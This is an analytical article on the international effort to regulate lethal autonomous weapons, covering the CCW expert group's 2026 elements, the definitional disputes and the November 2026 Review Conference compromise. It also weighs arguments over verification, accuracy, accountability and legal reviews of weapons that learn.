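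The best-known case is the Kargu-2, a small Turkish rotor drone that carries an explosive charge. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used such weapons against retreating fighters in 2020, and described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. Continental's *La ONU no encuentra el modo de regular el uso* summarises the panel as saying that the first attack by an autonomous drone may have happened there. This is uncertain because a drone that can attack without a link can also attack with a pilot in control. The panel did not establish that a Kargu-2 had chosen its own target or killed anyone, so the popular claim that this was the first killing by an autonomous weapon goes beyond the evidence.

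### A convention that any member can block

The Geneva talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. The CCW's 128 members include all the major military powers, according to a Dutch government briefing. A protocol on autonomous weapons could therefore apply to the countries developing them, although each country would still choose whether to join.

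The members decide by consensus, so a proposal passes only if no country objects. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, which relays a Guardian report, says the CCW has adopted no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. This criticism is largely fair. It overlooks a 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, but that protocol is mainly about clearing up after the fighting.

Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, and that the members then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts. In 2021 a majority of members said for the first time that they wanted curbs on autonomous weapons. The Seattle Times' *Killer robots aren’t science fiction; a push to ban them is growing* reports that that year's conference ended with only a vague statement about considering possible measures.

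Two years later the members asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UN, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty or a voluntary code, so this wording allowed countries that opposed a treaty to help write a text that might become one.

### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group met for 30 days over three years and worked from a draft by its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. He summarised the resulting elements in a session recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements define a lethal autonomous weapon and affirm that international humanitarian law applies to it. They require enough human control and judgement to comply with that law. They also include measures on responsibility and accountability, and measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, on the principle that people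 can understand its use and likely effects.

The official adoption date is 4 September, but the meeting ran into the early hours of the next day. The chair had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that lets delegates work past a deadline.

Russia and the United States secured important cuts before the text passed. The deletions included references to design and development, ethics, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that the two delegations spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day. They also removed a requirement for people to review targets identified by AI before an attack.

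The loss of "predictability" matters less than some of the other cuts, because the principle that people can understand a weapon's likely effects preserves part of what it would have required. Since the elements don't mention development, a country could argue that they allow it to build and store a weapon that it could never lawfully use. Without traceability, investigators may be unable to find out whether a person or a program chose a target.

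According to an article in Articles of War, a blog on military law, the report does little more than repeat existing humanitarian law. But the members now have an agreed text to debate, which they lacked in 2021. Türkiye accepted the report on the understanding that it creates no new legal duties, does not require constant human control and should not become the basis for a binding treaty.

### Which weapons fit the definition

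The *Rolling Text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), the experts' December draft, describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator". Under this draft, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the characteristics of its targets in advance, or if it is used only to destroy objects.

Delegates had argued over the word "identify". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, an earlier draft mentioned only selecting and engaging targets. Adding "identify" narrows the definition, because a government could claim that its weapon falls outside it if a person identified the target beforehand.

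Just before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group had understood the final definition. According to a UN transcript, the definition depends on what a system *is capable of* doing, regardless of what its makers designed it for or what it mainly does. He also distinguished a *specific group of targets*, such as one formation that officers have identified, from a class of targets, such as tanks in general. The definition covers a system that itself chooses which members of a class to attack.

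The table applies the draft definition and the chair's reading to four systems. The results are interpretations, since neither the chair nor the group ruled on individual products.

| System | What people decide | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode | When to switch the mode on, and whether to stop a launch | Yes |
| Drone that locks on to a target | Which vehicle to attack | No, if it can only follow that vehicle |
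| Fighter flown by AI | Depends on the weapon controls | Only if the AI can choose a target and fire |
| Maven | Which targets to attack, and when | No |

A Patriot in automatic mode is the clearest case, because it fires unless its crew intervene. The same battery appears to count even in semi-automatic mode, since it is still capable of firing without approval. In *Stopping Killer Robots*, Sauer (2016) argued for calling fixed defensive weapons such as the Phalanx ship gun "automatic" instead of "autonomous", because they repeat set actions within narrow limits. The distinction is useful for judging danger, but the chair's reading leaves little room for it. A weapon that is covered is not necessarily banned, and a country could keep its Patriots if it met the rules on control and judgement.

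Whether the drone falls under the definition depends on what it can do after losing its target. If the truck disappears under trees and the drone can only abandon the attack, a person has chosen the target. If the drone can look for another truck, it falls under the definition even if it never does so. A software update could therefore move a drone from one category to the other with no change that an observer could see.

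The AI agents that have flown the X-62A and other test fighters manoeuvred with simulated weapons, so they were not weapons themselves. Whether an armed version met the definition would depend on whether the program could fire by itself. If only the pilot could close the firing circuit, the aircraft would fall outside the definition, however much of the flying the AI did. The two accounts of Saab's Gripen tests disagree on this point.

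The talks don't cover Maven because decision-support systems have a human in the loop by definition, as Wolf notes in *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems*. Lavender is excluded for the same reason, since an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds still counts as a human in the loop. The talks do cover a Patriot aimed at incoming missiles.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

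The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal treaty negotiations that would finish within a year. The United States suggested five years, and France sought support for a mix of binding and voluntary rules, according to Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse*.

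About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The Guardian, as relayed by Antena 3, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a voluntary agreement, and China among those that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one.

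Russia did the most to obstruct the talks. On the first day it objected to observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced the members into informal sessions. Anonymous diplomats told The Guardian that the Russians were deliberately wasting time and that the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept. The diplomats may have had reasons to blame Russia, but even by their account the United States did not want a binding treaty.

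Shortly before 5 a.m. on Saturday, 21 November, the members agreed on a compromise. The expert group will "elaborate" an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports the conference president's remark that some delegations had refused to accept the word "negotiate". Procedural disputes also prevented the members from reviewing the convention, the task for which the conference is named.

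Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The choice of verb probably matters less than either side suggested, because the experts will draft rules whichever verb is used. The bigger weakness is that any member can still block the text or its legal status in 2028.

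Countries had shown much wider support a month earlier in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and decides by majority vote. According to Anews, the ICRC said that 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* records that the committee approved an earlier resolution in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Almost the same number of states supported both resolutions, but the 2023 text asked only for governments' views and a report. Neither vote created a legal duty, so voting yes was easier than accepting a treaty.

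### Would a treaty help?

Russia's main objection is that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons, and that each country should decide how its people control them. Existing law forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, but it doesn't specify how long a drone may search, over what area, or how much its user must know about what it might find there. One army might let a drone search for ten minutes over a field that scouts have just watched, while another lets the same model search a whole district for ten hours. Both could claim to have taken feasible precautions. Austria told the other members that common rules would avoid "a myriad of national approaches".

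Existing law also varies between countries. Türkiye and the United States have not joined Additional Protocol I of 1977, which sets out many of the detailed rules on targeting. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers is a useful precedent, because countries agreed to it even though general rules against unnecessary suffering already existed.

Verification is a more serious difficulty. Inspectors can count missiles, but two drones may differ only in their software, which a technician could change after the inspectors leave. This adds to the fear that rivals would sign a treaty and cheat. However, a ban can survive imperfect inspection if a country wouldn't gain by cheating. In the following invented example, two rivals each decide whether to deploy a type of autonomous weapon. The figures show one country's gain or loss, and its rival faces the same choice.

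| | Rival refrains | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Country refrains | 0 | −4 |
| Country deploys | 1 | −2 |

Deploying gives the country a better result whatever its rival does. Both therefore deploy and lose 2 each, although both would prefer zero. Now imagine that they have agreed to a ban, and that each will deploy the weapon if it catches the other cheating. If *q* is the chance of being caught, a cheat can expect:

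1 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 1 − 3q

Cheating is a losing choice when *q* is above one third. If deploying alone were worth 10 points, the chance of detection would have to be above 83% to deter cheating. A treaty with weak verification could therefore hold for a weapon that offers a small advantage, but probably not for one that a government believes could win a war. Real governments don't know these numbers, and they may disagree about whether anyone has cheated.

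A treaty would also have little direct effect on groups that do not sign it. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that autonomous weapons designed to target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless governments prohibit them. A ban would not stop a gang from modifying a commercial drone, but it could reduce the number of factories making better ones.

Supporters of these weapons also argue that machines may be more accurate than people. Russia told CCW members that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, and the United States has pointed to their precision. The Vincennes case gives this argument some support, since the crew was wrong about the airliner when the ship's computer was right. But a machine may be worse at telling a fighter with a bazooka from a civilian with a broom, or at recognising surrender.

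Average accuracy can also hide mistakes that all happen together. If 1,000 soldiers each make one decision a day and are wrong 2% of the time, they make about 20 mistakes daily. Suppose 1,000 drones also make one decision a day each, and all run the same software, which works perfectly except on the one day in 100 when snow covers the ground. Their average error rate is only 1%, but on the snowy day all 1,000 decisions may be wrong. Commanders might ground the drones after the first few mistakes, if they found out in time.

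Better accuracy is therefore a reason to permit particular weapons in conditions where tests support their use, and a treaty could permit them on those terms. It does not address the objection that machines should never decide to kill. Egypt's representative told the First Committee in 2023 that an algorithm can never determine what is ethical, even if it can determine what is legal.

Human Rights Watch and two other organisations also warn, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), that these weapons could erode accountability for unlawful attacks. The U.S. government (2020), however, has argued that machines are not "intervening moral agents" and that people who use them remain responsible for their decisions.

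The American position is right in principle, but courts usually convict a person of a war crime only if that person had a guilty state of mind. A commander who sends out a properly tested drone may not have had one if the drone unexpectedly attacks a bus. The country may still owe compensation, even though nobody goes to prison. A treaty could narrow this gap by requiring records of who set the drone's limits and what they knew. But it could not make a government publish an embarrassing inquiry, as shown by the delay over the findings on the Minab strike, which did not need an autonomous weapon.

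### Legal reviews of weapons that keep learning

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each country carries out its own reviews, and few publish them. The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

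A legal review works best when the weapon stays the same. An artillery shell that passes this year will behave in much the same way next year, but a program that learns after it enters service can start to behave differently from the version that was reviewed. Lawyers then have to decide when it has changed enough to need another review.

Small changes can add up, as in this invented case. A drone mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones when the lawyers approve it. Each later update raises that rate by a fifth, which the engineers consider too small to report. After *n* updates:

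error rate = 1% × 1.2^n

After ten updates the rate is 6.2%, more than six times what the lawyers approved. They would catch this by comparing every version with the one they first reviewed, but might miss it by comparing each version only with the last. GCSP's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* uses cyber weapons as a guide to when a review should be repeated, because programmers keep changing those weapons too.

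A weapon that learns during a mission is harder to review, because nobody can examine the new version before it attacks. For instance, a drone might learn in an evacuated town that every moving vehicle is military, then treat the cars of returning families as targets. Reading the code would not necessarily reveal the problem. *Banning Autonomous Weapons* argues that observing results is so far the best way to begin to understand how such programs work. This is a poor method for weapons, because the results observed are attacks.

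The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, which would probably rule out most weapons that learn during a mission. It also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Under a working paper from the ICRC (2026), other autonomous weapons could attack only military objectives *by nature*, such as tanks and missile launchers, whose character is military. A house where fighters are sleeping would not qualify, because it is a military objective only while they are using it, and that use can end within an hour.

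These limits match what is easier and harder for machines to judge. A tank looks much the same all year, while a wounded soldier who can no longer fight may look much like one taking aim. But a defending army could not use autonomous weapons against infantry, who are usually lawful targets, and an army short of soldiers might find this hard to accept. The limits also would not have protected the British Tornado in 2003, because a fighter jet is military by nature even when it belongs to an ally.

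### Routes outside the CCW

If a member blocks a binding text in 2028, supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, has suggested the General Assembly, where a majority could start the process. Countries that wanted to ban cluster munitions moved their negotiations outside the CCW for similar reasons and adopted their own treaty in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch told The Guardian that countries can negotiate a treaty in 15 months.

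This would be faster, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and they could stay out of this one too. A treaty without them would bind few of the armies most likely to use advanced autonomous weapons. It might still stigmatize the weapons and make them harder to sell. Supporters would have to choose between strict rules for willing countries and weaker rules that the major powers might accept.

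Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, by a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), argues that governments have options between a binding treaty and doing nothing. SIPRI's *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025) warns that countries may be missing a chance to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI.

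The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits are part of those wider discussions. The Netherlands hosted the first in The Hague in 2023, and South Korea hosted the second in Seoul in 2024. The summits produced voluntary statements on matters such as human responsibility and testing. At the Hague summit, the United States also launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, which more than 50 governments have since endorsed. Those governments promise, among other things, to carry out legal reviews, train the people who use military AI, and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways.

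These promises have no legal force, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed the American declaration. But the promises apply to military AI in general, so they can cover decision-support systems such as Maven, which the Geneva definition leaves out. Without waiting for a treaty, an army could use them to require newer pictures before a strike or more time for each review.

In 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal discussions on military AI in Geneva, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against.
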